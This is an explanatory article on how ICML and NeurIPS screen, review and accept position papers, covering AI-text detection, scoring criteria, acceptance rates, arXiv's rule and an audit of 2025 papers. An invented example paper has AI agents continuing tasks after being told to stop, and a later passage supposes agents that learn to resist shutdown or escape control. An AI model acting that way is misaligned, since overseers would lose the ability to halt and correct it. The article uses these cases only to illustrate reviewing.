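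### The same method at a workshop

The organisers of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop at ICML 2026 later applied the NeurIPS scoring method, with the same version of Pangram, to the workshop's submissions and reviews. Submissions rose from 143 in 2024 to 801 in 2026. Over the same period, the share with a single author rose from 9% to 24%, and single-author papers contained more AI text than average.

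The results give some support to the NeurIPS chairs' worry about the burden on reviewers. The organisers, who are specialists in the subject, often read an abstract three times without understanding what it claimed. Papers with a lot of flagged text were much less likely to be accepted, and over 90% of the papers chosen as spotlights had less than a quarter of their text flagged. This doesn't show that writing with AI makes a paper worse, because weaker researchers may rely on AI more and reviewers may mark down a style they recognise.

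Reviewers also used AI. Half of the 2026 reviews contained at least one flagged passage, and Pangram flagged 17% of all reviews in full. For 24 heavily AI-written papers, the organisers compared a review that seemed to be AI-generated with one that seemed to be human-written. Scores were 1.38 points higher on average in the reviews that seemed to be generated. If that pattern holds elsewhere, a conference that screens its papers but not its reviews will give AI-generated papers an advantage.

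The workshop organisers used Pangram differently in deciding which papers to reject. They used it to flag suspicious abstracts and a second program to look for invented references, and one of them then read every paper that either program had flagged. They desk-rejected 59 papers, and only for an incomprehensible abstract or serious fabrication of citations, so a Pangram flag alone would not have kept a paper from review.

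## How reviewers judge an argument without new experiments

A paper that passes screening goes to reviewers. For a research paper, they verify the proofs and check whether the experiments test the hypotheses, which is often the slowest part of reviewing, according to ICML's 2026 reviewer instructions. A position paper may contain neither proofs nor experiments, so its reviewers mostly have to assess the reasoning. In 2026, ICML let some main-track reviewers use language models to understand papers and polish reviews, but banned their use in reviewing position papers.

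### The eight criteria at ICML

ICML's 2026 call lists eight criteria. Reviewers assess seven of them on a form, some with a yes or no and others with a score from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent).

| Criterion | On the form | What a reviewer can check | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Yes or no, with a separate question on the title | Whether the authors recommend something | Whether the position is obvious |
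| Support | 1 to 4 | Whether the cited works contain the claims, and whether the calculations are right | Whether the evidence is enough for the conclusion |
| Significance | 1 to 4 | Whether the authors give reasons, such as how many people a practice affects | How much those reasons weigh |
| Discussion potential | 1 to 4 | Whether researchers already disagree about the issue | Whether a debate would be constructive |
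| Alternative views | Yes or no | Whether the main body has a section that answers an opposing view | Whether it is the best view the other side has |
| Call to action | No question | Whether the authors name the steps and who should take them | Whether those people plausibly could |
| Communication quality | 1 to 4, as "argument clarity" | Whether the claim is easy to find and the terms keep one meaning | How difficult a paper on a hard subject may be |
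| Context | 1 to 4, as "related work" | Whether important works or events are missing | Whether adding them would change the conclusion |

The yes-or-no question on alternative views does not measure how good the section is. Suppose a paper argues for more safety tests, and its section on alternative views rebuts the claim that testing is pointless but omits the more serious objection that models can recognise the tests. Many reviewers would still answer yes because the section exists. A reviewer who knows the field can point out the omission in the comments or lower the score for support, but a newcomer may not realise that a stronger objection is missing.

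In 2026, ICML made high marks for significance harder to earn by asking whether a paper's position was important, rather than its topic, as it had in 2025. Under the old wording, a paper about human extinction could score well even if it only recommended that researchers share a glossary of risks. Its authors would now have to show that the glossary would make a difference. ICML made the same change to its wording on discussion potential.

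Reviewers can criticise a vague call to action in their comments, but there is no score for it, so each reviewer decides how much it counts.

They also give an overall rating, for which ICML now provides less guidance than it used to. In 2024, ICML used a ten-point scale and described every point. An 8 or a 9 required an important issue that had not yet been widely discussed, and for a 9 the issue had to affect the entire ICML community rather than just a sub-area. A solid argument about an issue that had already received attention but remained unresolved earned a 7. A specialised paper therefore had trouble getting above 8, however good its argument was. The 2026 scale for position papers runs from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept) with no descriptions, although the main track's scale has them. Reviewers can decide for themselves whether excellent support makes up for a narrow subject,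 which makes their ratings harder to compare.

### Why a reviewer need not agree

ICML's review form includes the instruction "Do not comment on whether you agree with the paper's position." Reviewers can therefore recommend a paper whose conclusion they reject, and agreement is no reason to be lenient.

Researchers in human-computer interaction faced this problem earlier, when their main conference had begun to welcome argument papers but its reviewers had little experience of them. *On peer reviewing argument papers* (Bardzell, 2012) argues that an essay can rarely compel agreement as a scientific report can, so its value must lie elsewhere. Bardzell's example is a 1958 book on aesthetics by the philosopher Monroe Beardsley. Philosophers attacked the book for decades. One of them, Noël Carroll, kept returning to it because he found its position the most fully worked out on any question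 in the subject, even when he ended up rejecting it. A reviewer who insisted on agreeing with the book would have turned it down, even though much later work depended on it.

Bardzell suggests that reviewers ask whether a paper develops a controversial view better than before, whether it draws useful distinctions, and whether writing a reply would force them to think more clearly. Bardzell adds that reviewers should be wary of weak papers that argue for views they share, because a bad argument discredits everyone who holds the view.

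Bardzell also tells reviewers not to ask whether an argument is convincing or whether its author is fully justified. ICML does have reviewers score how well a position is supported, and with good reason. A philosopher loses little by spending a week on a false theory of art, but position papers contain recommendations for laboratories and governments, and acting on a false premise can do harm.

A reader can learn from a position without accepting it. In *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), an ICML position paper, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued that gradual improvements in AI could erode people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. *Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a response on the Alignment Forum, credits them with "a great point" about cultural evolution but denies that they have found a separate risk. It argues that the convincing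 versions of the argument depend either on misaligned AI or on a few people gaining too much power. A reviewer who agrees could ask for a scenario that needs neither and still recommend acceptance.

The rule is hard to enforce because a reviewer who dislikes a conclusion can give the paper a low score for support. ICML publishes the reviews of accepted papers, which helps a little, but it keeps those of rejected papers private unless the authors opt in. Outsiders are therefore least likely to see the reviews in which bias did the most harm. For its 2025 track, NeurIPS had a process for judging complaints about reviewers' behavior, but did not design it to change their scores.

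### Premises, inference and importance

A reviewer judging an argument has to decide whether its premises are true, whether the conclusion follows from them, and whether the conclusion matters. ICML's support criterion covers both of the first two questions, so a low score can mean either that a premise is false or that the conclusion doesn't follow. Authors need to know which, because they would fix the two problems differently.

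Authors usually support their premises with published results, which a reviewer can look up. A small experiment can also support a premise, though usually a modest one. If one agent ignores a command to stop, the author has shown that this can happen but not how often.

Sometimes a short calculation is enough to support an argument. dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025) lists "Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints", by Sam Bowyer, Laurence Aitchison and Desi Ivanova, among the position papers. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which researchers often use to put a margin of error on a test score. If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the usual formula for the standard error is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). A model that gets 20 out of 20 has *p* = 1, so the formula gives an error of zero, as if the model could never make a mistake. An exact calculation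 gives a 95% confidence interval from about 83% to 100%. Anyone can verify this in a few minutes, and it supports the paper's recommendation without new data from a language model.

Formal models are most useful for checking an argument's inference, because the author has to state every assumption and a reviewer can then check that the conclusion follows. But a proof can't show that the assumptions hold in practice. In the same ICML track, Elliot Meyerson and Xin Qiu called for asymptotic analysis of systems built from language-model agents, which means working out how the computation they need grows with the size of the task. Such an analysis could show that one way of dividing up the work needs far fewer model calls than another. Whether that is true in practice would still depend on assumptions such as how often a call fails.

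Historical cases can show that something is possible and how much damage it did, so they help support an argument's premises and its importance, but they are weaker support for its inferences. Ruth Appel's 2025 paper "Generative AI Regulation Can Learn from Social Media Regulation" depends on comparing the two technologies. A reviewer can check what social media regulators did, but has to judge whether generative AI is similar in the ways that made those rules succeed or fail.

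Some authors accept established results and dispute what others infer from them. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that small changes to an input will not change a model's output. In *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue, without needing to find an error in anyone's proof, that this guarantee leaves important gaps in security and that the word "guaranteed" may lead users to expect too much.

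Two sides can also share a dataset and disagree only about what follows from it. In the 2026 ICML position paper "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially", Haosen Ge, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani argue that data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, do not support METR's own claim of exponential growth since 2019. A reviewer with the data could fit both exponential and non-exponential curves to it. Later measurements might favour either side, but the paper's reviewers could only judge whether the conclusion followed from the data available in early 2026.

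### The "north-star" paper

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, made a long argument at ICML without new experiments. They describe six "traps" that make it harder for researchers to choose good goals, and claim that talk of AGI makes each one worse. One trap is the illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word for different goals and so believe they agree. Another is "generality debt", which means relying on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. They recommend more specific goals, a wider variety of them, and a larger role for other disciplines and communities in choosing them.

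Most of the paper's premises come from published work, and the claim that researchers define AGI in conflicting ways is easy to check. The paper also acknowledges that some supporters of AGI discuss these disagreements openly. It is less careful in claiming that "the vast majority of references to AGI" fall into the first trap, because it supports this only with examples, which can't establish a majority. A reviewer could fairly ask for a count from a sample, or for "many" instead of "the vast majority".

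The inference is harder to assess because, as the authors accept, several of the traps exist even without AGI as a goal. Researchers chase top benchmark scores for money and reputation, and they might do the same under any other goal. To support the recommendation, the authors need to show that the goal of AGI makes the problem worse and that dropping it would help. One of their examples is ARC, a benchmark that François Chollet designed to measure progress towards general intelligence. They say that its supporters hoped to make research less uniform, but that it became another contest for high scores, with intense media attention. This fits their claim but doesn't show what would have happened under a different goal.

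In the paper's lay summary, the authors say the strongest alternative they consider is to define AGI better. They give three replies. First, if the field needs specific and varied goals, it should avoid a single unifying goal. Second, even a well-defined AGI would keep a cultural significance that makes it harder for researchers to separate hype from reality. Third, if researchers still want a shared goal, it should be to support and benefit people.

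A critic could answer that "benefiting people" is at least as vague as AGI, and that if researchers can openly debate what it means, they can do the same with AGI. The reply about hype is therefore the most important of the three, because only it gives a reason to treat AGI differently from other contested goals. That reply depends on the claim that better definitions would not reduce the hype, which is a factual question researchers could study.

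The paper had discussion potential. Tech Policy Press interviewed three of its authors in *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, for an audience well beyond ICML. But public interest is weak evidence that an argument is sound, so a reviewer could consistently give this paper a 4 for discussion and a 2 for support.

### Two reviewers who accept the same facts

The invented paper "Position: AI Agents Should Stop on Command Even If Stopping Does Damage" might add a small experiment that interrupts agents 400 times while they are moving records between databases. In half the runs, the agent has to halt at once, and 30 of those 200 halts (15%) damage some records. In the other half, the agent may first reach a safe stopping point. These agents damage nothing, but in 6 of the 200 runs (3%) they use the permission to carry on with the task.

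The author then argues as follows:

1. Let *D* be the average harm when a halt damages records, and *V* the average harm when an agent carries on.
2. Halting at once does less harm overall if 0.03 × *V* is greater than 0.15 × *D*, which means that *V* must be more than five times *D*.
3. A highly capable agent that carried on could escape human control, so *V* is far more than five times *D*.
4. Developers should therefore make all agents halt at once.

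Two reviewers, Ana and Ben, accept the measurements and the algebra. They also agree that losing control of a highly capable agent would be much worse than damaging five databases.

| Criterion | What both reviewers see | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | The title tells developers what to do, and many would object | Yes | Yes |
| Support | An experiment and a four-step argument | 3 | 2 |
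| Significance | Companies already let agents change important records | 3 | 3 |
| Discussion potential | Safety researchers and software engineers would disagree about it | 4 | 4 |
| Alternative views | The author answers the case for a safe stopping point | Yes | Yes |
| Call to action | Developers should change the default and publish test results | No score | No score |
| Communication quality | The steps are easy to follow | 3 | 3 |
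| Context | One older paper on shutdown is missing, but it would not change the conclusion | 3 | 3 |
| Overall rating | | 5 (accept) | 2 (reject) |

They disagree at step 3. The 3% comes from today's agents, which did nothing worse than waste a few minutes when they carried on. The very large value of *V* applies to future agents, and nobody has measured how often those would carry on. Ben thinks the author can't multiply the rate for one kind of agent by the harm from another. If better training cut the rate to 0.01%, for example, *V* would have to be more than 1,500 times *D*.

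Ana has noticed the same gap but thinks the argument still holds. Losing control of a powerful agent could easily be more than 1,500 times as bad as damaging a database, so the exact rate hardly matters. Ben replies that the argument then doesn't depend on the experiment, and that similar reasoning would justify almost any precaution against a disaster, however unlikely.

Ben's low score is legitimate under ICML's rule, because Ben could make the same objection while wanting agents to halt at once. The score would not be legitimate if Ben had written that protecting hospital records should always come first, since that only rejects the author's position. The author can also respond to Ben's objection, either by limiting the recommendation to highly capable agents and defending it by the size of the possible harm, or by testing a series of increasingly capable models to see whether the more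 capable ones carry on more often.

Ana and Ben give different overall ratings partly because ICML doesn't tell them how to combine the scores. Ana lets the 4 for discussion potential make up for some weakness in the argument, while Ben thinks a paper with an invalid step in its argument shouldn't appear in the proceedings. ICML also asks reviewers to use the two borderline ratings sparingly, which pushes their overall ratings further apart.

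### How NeurIPS changed the emphasis

In 2025, its first year, the NeurIPS position paper track would have treated this paper much as ICML does. Its seven criteria were the same as ICML's except for the call to action, and its stated goal was to stimulate discussion. In 2026, the NeurIPS chairs shifted the emphasis to the quality of the argument and stopped letting authors assume that a subject deserves discussion because people consider it "hot".

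NeurIPS evaluates position papers in 2026 for novelty, rigour and significance, as it does papers in its other tracks. The call has no separate criterion for discussion potential, though authors should still "invite discussion and refutation". A paper is significant if it makes a novel and rigorous contribution to a debate that is, or should be, of current interest. A paper with a weak argument would therefore not count as significant, even if its subject is important. The call also no longer contains the 2025 statement that reviewers need not agree with a position, although it says the track "aims at pluralism".

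Ben's objection would therefore probably count for more at NeurIPS. The organisers require technical research behind claims about machine learning systems, and the paper's author has none on how often future agents would carry on. Not every author has to run experiments, though. A legal scholar arguing that companies should compensate writers whose books a model has memorised could cite other people's measurements of memorisation. The scholar would still need a legal or ethical argument for what companies owe those writers.

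Claims about systems that don't exist yet are harder to judge because nobody can test them directly. An author can make such a claim conditional, for example by arguing that if agents learn to resist shutdown, developers will need a way to stop them that the agents can't disable. Reviewers can then judge the inference separately from the forecast. The author still needs some evidence that the condition might come true, or the recommendation wouldn't be urgent.

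NeurIPS makes this stricter demand but is also open to methods from other disciplines, and authors can tell the organisers which methods they used so that the paper goes to suitable reviewers. Two ICML papers from 2025 show how varied these methods could be. One uses principles from the study of animal cognition to improve tests of language models, and the other treats the evaluation of generative AI as a social science measurement problem.

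To judge a paper without new experiments, NeurIPS needs reviewers who understand the methods its argument uses. The position track now shares a reviewer pool with the other tracks, which should provide more of the technical expertise the chairs wanted after the complaints of 2025. The pool is less likely to provide historians or lawyers. A machine learning researcher reviewing a historical argument may accept a poor comparison because the sources look impressive, or reject a good one because it has no numbers.

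### Whether reviewers favour provocation or agreement

Critics could object that these criteria favour provocative papers. ICML scores discussion potential and welcomes controversial topics, so an author may do better with an exaggerated claim than with a modest one that every reader would accept. The 2024 scale added to this incentive by reserving the highest ratings for issues with a wide impact.

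A paper that merely annoys people should do badly on ICML's other criteria, because reviewers score support separately and the discussion has to be constructive. ICML has also accepted many papers that provoke hardly anyone. In 2025 it gave spotlights, a distinction above an ordinary poster, to the paper on margins of error and to one titled "Language model developers should report train-test overlap". Reviewers clearly do not require a provocative claim, though a list of accepted papers can't show how many equally modest ones ICML rejected.

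The opposite worry is that reviewers will favour papers they already agree with, regardless of the rules. People tend to find an argument sounder when they like its conclusion, and they may not notice this. Reviewers might then demand stronger evidence at every step from an author with an unpopular position.

The change at NeurIPS probably reduces the first problem but may worsen the second. A reviewer who thinks a paper is wrong can still honestly give it a high score for discussion potential. Without that score, more depends on how well argued the paper seems, the judgment that a reviewer's own opinion influences most. The change is still reasonable for papers that recommend costly action, since a lively debate doesn't make up for a false premise. But it makes the rule about agreement more important, and NeurIPS would do well to restore that rule to the call.

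Area chairs can guard against this bias by asking reviewers to name the premise or step they reject. ICML's form already helps, because its instructions limit reviewers to questions whose answers would probably change their opinion, clear up a confusion or address a critical limitation. Ben, for example, could ask how often more capable agents carry on. A reviewer who gives a low score for support and can't think of any answer that would raise it may be objecting to the conclusion.

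ICML could also measure the bias. Its form has no place for reviewers to record whether they agree with a paper, so the organisers can't compare agreement with scores. They could ask reviewers this after the ratings are in, and hide the answers from authors and area chairs. If reviewers gave much higher support scores to papers they agreed with, and other reviewers of the same papers did not, the organisers would know that the rule was failing.

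## From reviews to acceptance, and what acceptance brings

In its 2025 pilot, NeurIPS accepted or rejected position papers without a rebuttal. The pilot had so many other problems that the organisers redesigned most of the process for 2026.

### A track without rebuttals

In NeurIPS's *What’s Next on the Position Paper Track* (2025), the chairs argued that authors mostly use rebuttals to clear up misunderstandings about experimental details. Reviewers of position papers were not evaluating experiments, so the chairs saw less need for a private exchange and wanted authors to debate the substance in public, on OpenReview or anywhere else. In its later account of the year, NeurIPS added that rebuttals can be biased and expose reviewers to "peer review bullying", and that the track had a tight timetable.

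In the survey that replaced rebuttals, authors could explain how they would change the paper in response to the reviews and ask for adjudication if they thought a reviewer had behaved improperly. Area chairs and track chairs could see all their answers when making decisions.

Adjudication dealt with reviewers' conduct, not their scores. If a reviewer gave a paper the lowest score and the review seemed to describe some other paper, the author could report this, and the area chair could then give the review little weight. If a reviewer had read the paper carefully but misunderstood a step in the argument, the author could explain the mistake in the survey but could not discuss it with the reviewer.

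The chairs' first reason for dropping rebuttals was weak, because a reviewer can misread an argument as easily as an experiment. In the invented example of the paper about stopping AI agents, the author could have offered Ben a narrower recommendation in a rebuttal, and Ben might have raised the score. Public debate was a poor substitute while the papers were under review, because authors who defended their work openly risked revealing their identities.

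The worry about bullying was more reasonable, especially for papers on divisive subjects. The 2026 organisers called adjudication "noisy" but said it had identified some cases of misconduct.

### Missing reviewers and late decisions

The chairs planned to assign papers to reviewers on 3 July 2025, open the author survey in the week of 10 August and announce decisions on 18 September. But NeurIPS later reported that around 35% of reviewers were unresponsive, and the organisers wanted at least three reviews of every paper.

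If each paper has three reviewers, and each reviewer independently has a 35% chance of not responding, only 27% of papers (0.65³) would receive all three reviews. Assigning five reviewers per paper would still leave nearly a quarter of papers with fewer than three reviews, and assigning seven would leave about 6%.

The chairs had to find many emergency reviewers. They attributed this partly to the new format, which left reviewers unsure what was expected of them, and concluded that future chairs should assign more reviewers than they need. They announced the decisions in a post on 2 October, two weeks after the planned date.

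When the delay became clear, the chairs emailed authors to suggest that they prepare their papers for other conferences before the decisions came out. Machine learning conferences generally refuse papers that are under review elsewhere, so authors had to either withdraw from NeurIPS without knowing the result or wait and risk missing the next deadline. Some missed deadlines, and the organisers apologised.

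### Why NeurIPS accepted only 40 papers

NeurIPS accepted 40 of the 496 position papers that remained after desk rejections and withdrawals (8%), or 6% of all 657 submissions. The main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 papers (24.5%), according to the forum post *NeurIPS 2025 Decision Storm* (root, 2025). At that rate, the position track would have accepted about 120 of the 496.

The chairs kept the number small to give each paper more publicity. They planned new presentation formats and individual advice to authors on communicating their arguments, which they thought they could do properly only for a small group.

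The chairs turned down papers with high scores. Some had "high technical merit" but required specialised expertise, which the chairs thought might limit how many people could join the discussion. Others focused more on methods and implementation than the chairs wanted for the first year. An author whose subject is too specialised would have to choose a different one, rather than repair a weak argument and submit the paper elsewhere.

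Authors complained that the track was exclusive and represented too few viewpoints. The chairs stood by their choice for 2025, but recommended that future tracks have the resources to accept a larger share of submissions. They acknowledged that the process had been difficult for authors used to other conferences. NeurIPS does not appear to have reported whether the extra publicity brought the 40 papers a wider audience, so it is hard to say whether that publicity justified turning away some 80 others.

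### What NeurIPS changed in 2026

In 2026 the organisers restored the discussion between authors and reviewers. The shared reviewer pool addresses the complaint about technical topics and also prevents two tracks from each assigning the same person a full load of papers.

The organisers also introduced a penalty for late reviews. If someone doesn't review position papers on time, NeurIPS can withhold the reviews of that person's own submissions, even those in the main track. This leaves the reviewer less time to prepare a response, but it does the same to co-authors who did nothing wrong. The penalty has no effect on reviewers who haven't submitted anything. Lawyers and philosophers who review only for the position track are less likely than machine learning researchers to have submitted a paper, so the track may still have trouble getting reviews from the people best able to judge some of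 its papers.

The organisers intended to bring acceptance rates closer to those of the other tracks, which should mean many more than 40 papers. The track received 969 submissions, nearly 50% more than in 2025. Between 668 and 791 remained after the rejections for AI-written text, depending on how many of the 123 authors asked for evidence could supply it. At the main track's 2025 rate, roughly 165 to 195 papers would be accepted, or somewhat fewer if the organisers also rejected papers for other reasons.

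The actual number does not appear to be available yet, although authors were due to receive decisions on 24 September. NeurIPS has published figures for smaller parts of its 2026 programme, including the 16 papers accepted in its reproducibility challenge (*MLRC 2026*, 2026).

### How many papers ICML accepts

ICML has not limited its track in the same way. ICML's *Fact Sheet* (2025) lists 73 position papers and 3,260 main-track papers for that year's conference, so about one accepted paper in 46 was a position paper. The main-track submission total comes from an ICML email quoted in a forum thread, *ICML 2025 Review Results are Coming! Fair or a Total Disaster?* (2025). ICML lists 215 position papers for 2026.

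| Track | Papers considered | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 496 | 40 | 8.1% |
| NeurIPS main track, 2025 | 21,575 | 5,290 | 24.5% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 969 submitted | No figure found | Unknown |
| ICML position papers, 2025 | No figure found | 73 | Unknown |
| ICML main track, 2025 | 12,107 | 3,260 | 26.9% |
| ICML position papers, 2026 | No figure found | 215 | Unknown |

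ICML does not appear to have published how many position papers it received in either year, so outsiders cannot calculate the acceptance rate. If the 2025 rate had matched the main track's, ICML would have received about 270 position papers, well under half the number NeurIPS received a few months later. Submissions may have been that low, or the track may have been more selective than the main one.

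The official figure of 73 is open to some doubt. Adding the 40 papers at NeurIPS makes 113, but Yang and colleagues examined 191 position papers in their study of the two 2025 tracks. They may have included papers that were not accepted. But if all 191 were accepted, ICML must have taken about 150, and its number of position papers would have grown by around 40% in 2026, rather than nearly tripling as the official figure implies.

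### What an accepted author gets

ICML publishes accepted position papers in the same proceedings as research papers, although dblp, an index of computer science publications, lists the 2025 position papers under a separate heading. NeurIPS asks in its 2026 call for perspectives that "would otherwise not find a place in the NeurIPS proceedings".

Authors also present their work at the conference. In 2025, ICML chose a few position papers for talks, including "AI Safety should prioritize the Future of Work" by Sanchaita Hazra, Bodhisattwa Prasad Majumder and Tuhin Chakrabarty. Most authors present a poster and answer questions about it. More than 8,000 people attended ICML that year, but a poster reaches only a small share of them. On the afternoon of 8 July 2026, the schedule put about 30 position papers in one session of an hour and three-quarters. This supports the NeurIPS chairs' worry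 that each author in a large track would get little attention.

For many authors, the main benefit of acceptance may be a line on their CV. A hiring committee that counts papers at leading conferences will probably treat a position paper like any other, but one looking for new results may discount it. ICML's compulsory "Position:" title prefix makes these papers easy to spot.

Since reviewers need not agree with a paper, ICML can accept papers that contradict each other. Two of its 2026 papers present opposing views on model collapse, the decline in quality that can occur when models train on earlier models' output. Devon Jarvis and four co-authors argue that model collapse threatens low-resource communities because rarer kinds of data disappear first. Rylan Schaeffer and three co-authors argue that the literature uses eight different definitions of the term, that several of the feared outcomes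 are easy to avoid, and that attention to it distracts from more likely harms. ICML scheduled both papers for the same session. A journalist or official who cites either paper as the view of "a leading AI conference" would misrepresent the conference.

### arXiv's rule

Acceptance also has a benefit that did not exist when the tracks began. Since October 2025, authors have needed it to post a position paper or survey article in arXiv's computer science section, under the rule announced in *Attention Authors*. Authors must document the acceptance, and moderators will probably reject a paper submitted without this evidence, according to dw64's summary of the announcement on the website Feedbagel. arXiv made the change because of an "unmanageable influx" of both kinds of paper.

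The announcement mentions journals and conferences, so acceptance at a workshop may not be enough. arXiv does not appear to have published how many position papers it has rejected since the announcement, or how its moderators distinguish them from research papers. A title that begins with "Position:" clearly identifies a position paper, but many papers combine an argument with a small experiment, so authors who want to post early have a reason to drop the prefix and present the experiment as the main contribution. If many do so, arXiv will receive more papers with experiments run mainly to get past the moderators.

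Before the rule, authors could post a position paper as soon as they finished it, and other researchers could read and cite it during review. Rejection meant that the authors missed out on a line on their CV and a presentation. Now it also keeps the paper out of the place where most machine learning researchers look for new work.

The delay can be long. An author whose position paper was rejected by NeurIPS in September 2026 might try ICML next. *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*, by Huang, Mairal and colleagues, gives the submission deadline as 22 January. If the position track follows the same timetable, the author will probably not hear back until the spring, about a year after first submitting to NeurIPS. By then, newer models may have made any claims in the paper about what AI systems can do out of date.

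Authors can still post the paper on a personal website or a forum in the meantime. This works well for people who already have an audience. It helps unknown authors much less, and they gain the most from anonymous review.

arXiv had good reason to act, because its moderators can screen papers but do not have the time to referee them. But the rule shifts the work to conferences, which have their own shortage of reviewers. It may also encourage more people to submit to the position tracks, since a conference is now one of the few ways into arXiv. The rise in NeurIPS submissions from 657 to 969 came in the first year after the rule, though the growing ease of writing papers with AI could explain it just as well.

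The rule also gives track chairs more power. NeurIPS turned away strong papers in 2025 because they were too specialised, but their authors still had four weeks to post them on arXiv before the rule took effect. If a conference did the same today, a sound argument could stay off arXiv because too few attendees would want to discuss it. The chairs might reasonably leave such a paper out of a programme of 40, but the few readers interested in it would then have a harder time finding it.

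## What the 2025 tracks contained

Yang and colleagues audited the 2025 tracks, classifying position papers by the kind of claim each made. About three-quarters argued for changing something the field already does, such as how it tests models. Far fewer proposed a task or commitment the field had not yet taken up. Yang and colleagues relied on this audit when they called for more papers on new research directions.

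### Which papers they could see

Yang and colleagues collected all 191 papers that OpenReview showed publicly with a readable PDF and at least one complete review, 95 from NeurIPS and 96 from ICML. These include all 40 papers that NeurIPS accepted and 73 that ICML accepted. The ICML figure matches the conference's official count, which removes the doubt about it. The other 78 papers, 55 from NeurIPS and 23 from ICML, were not accepted.

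Those 78 are a small part of what the conferences rejected. NeurIPS considered 496 papers in full, so it must have rejected about 456, and the pool contains only 12% of them. The most likely reason is that NeurIPS, like ICML, kept rejected papers private unless their authors opted in. Yang and colleagues point out that withdrawn and desk-rejected papers are not public, but NeurIPS had already excluded both groups from the 496, so they don't explain most of the missing papers.

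For this reason, the share of accepted papers in the pool is not an acceptance rate. NeurIPS accepted 42% of its papers in the pool (40 of 95) but 8% of the papers it considered. ICML accepted 76% of its papers in the pool, and its acceptance rate is unknown.

Some papers also appear in the pool twice. Seven of the 23 rejected ICML papers are among the NeurIPS rejections under the same title, and an eighth seems to be there under a new title.

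### Four types of claim

Yang and colleagues sorted the papers into four types by their main claim. They call direction-setting claims "normative", although reformist claims are also about what people ought to do. They don't list each paper's label, so the titles in the table are only plausible examples.

| Claim type | What the authors do | Plausible example | All 191 papers | The 113 accepted papers |
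|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformist | Propose a change to an existing practice | "Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models" | 143 (74.9%) | 85 (75.2%) |
| Direction-setting | Propose a direction, task or commitment that the field does not yet pursue | "We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models" | 33 (17.3%) | 21 (18.6%) |
| Descriptive | Describe the state of the field without a clear recommendation | "Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different" | 11 (5.8%) | 5 (4.4%) |
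| Predictive | Make a testable claim about where the field is heading | "The Future of Bayesian Prediction Is Prior-Fitted" | 4 (2.1%) | 2 (1.8%) |

The last column is the most reliable because the pool contains every accepted paper. Nobody knows how the missing rejected papers would change the column before it. For example, if half of the 401 missing NeurIPS papers set new directions, such papers would make up about 45% of all the papers NeurIPS considered, instead of the 23% in the pool.

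Google's Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, read and classified each paper three times, and Yang and colleagues kept the majority label. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then labeled the same papers and agreed with Gemini on the claim type of 85% of them. Yang and colleagues treat this figure as an upper limit because Claude could see Gemini's answers. One person also labeled the papers without seeing either model's answers and agreed with Gemini on 81%.

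An agreement of 81% is less impressive than it sounds. Someone who labelled every paper "reformist" without reading it would have agreed with Gemini on 75%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *p*ₒ with the agreement *p*ₑ expected by chance:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Yang and colleagues did not calculate κ, which measures agreement beyond chance. If their annotator used the four labels as often as Gemini did, the agreement expected by chance (*p*ₑ) would be about 0.595 and κ about 0.53, roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Even if every disagreement concerned a paper that Gemini had wrongly called reformist, reformist papers would still be a majority, at 56% of the pool.

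A more serious problem is that Gemini used a broader definition of "reformist" than the one in the table. Its instructions defined a reformist paper as one that "proposes a specific method, practice, or institutional change", without requiring the change to be to something that already existed. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025), one of the audited papers, calls for a new kind of conference track. This could count as a commitment the field does not yet pursue under the table's definition, but Gemini's instructions make the paper reformist because it proposes an institutional change. The same goes for *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation*, which calls for a mechanism that few systems had. The broader wording probably moved some papers out of the direction-setting group, but we can't tell how many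 without the individual labels.

"Reformist" also does not always mean "critical". Yang and colleagues say in their abstract that three-quarters of the papers criticise an existing benchmark, evaluation or methodology, but by their own figures, criticism of an existing benchmark or dataset was the main contribution of only 23%.

### Evidence and ratings

Yang and colleagues also wanted to know how much practical material came with each argument. They call such material an "artifact" and scored it from 0 to 5:

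- 0: the paper contains only argument.
- 1: it mentions existing results in passing.
- 2: it reanalyses or seriously criticises an existing benchmark or dataset.
- 3: it proposes an experiment that someone could run, but the authors do not run it.
- 4: it reports a study or small experiment on which the thesis depends.
- 5: it comes with a dataset, benchmark, model or tool that others can use to build on the position or contest it.

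The average score was 3.08 and the most common was 4, which 43% of the papers received. 24 papers (12.6%) had no artifact. So although neither track required new experiments, many authors ran some kind of study.

Reviewers did not seem to give higher ratings to papers with higher artifact scores. The Spearman correlation between scores and ratings, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.042 overall, −0.028 at NeurIPS and 0.067 at ICML. None of these figures differs reliably from zero.

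Reviewers may have had a mild preference for papers with more empirical material, but a strong one is unlikely. With 191 papers, the margin of error allows a correlation of up to about 0.18. Random errors in the scores also pull the measured correlation towards zero, and the two models gave the same artifact score to only half of the papers. If only half of the variation in the scores reflected real differences between papers, the true correlation could be as high as 0.26. Yang and colleagues are therefore too confident in arguing that scoring errors could not have masked a meaningful correlation.

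Reviewers who followed their instructions would also be expected to produce a weak link. The score records what kind of material a paper contains, not how good it is or whether the argument needed it. Papers without any artifact had an average rating of 6.51 out of 10, slightly above the 6.40 for papers built on a measurement study. This is somewhat encouraging for authors with a purely conceptual argument, but it comes from only 24 papers, all either accepted or among the few visible rejections.

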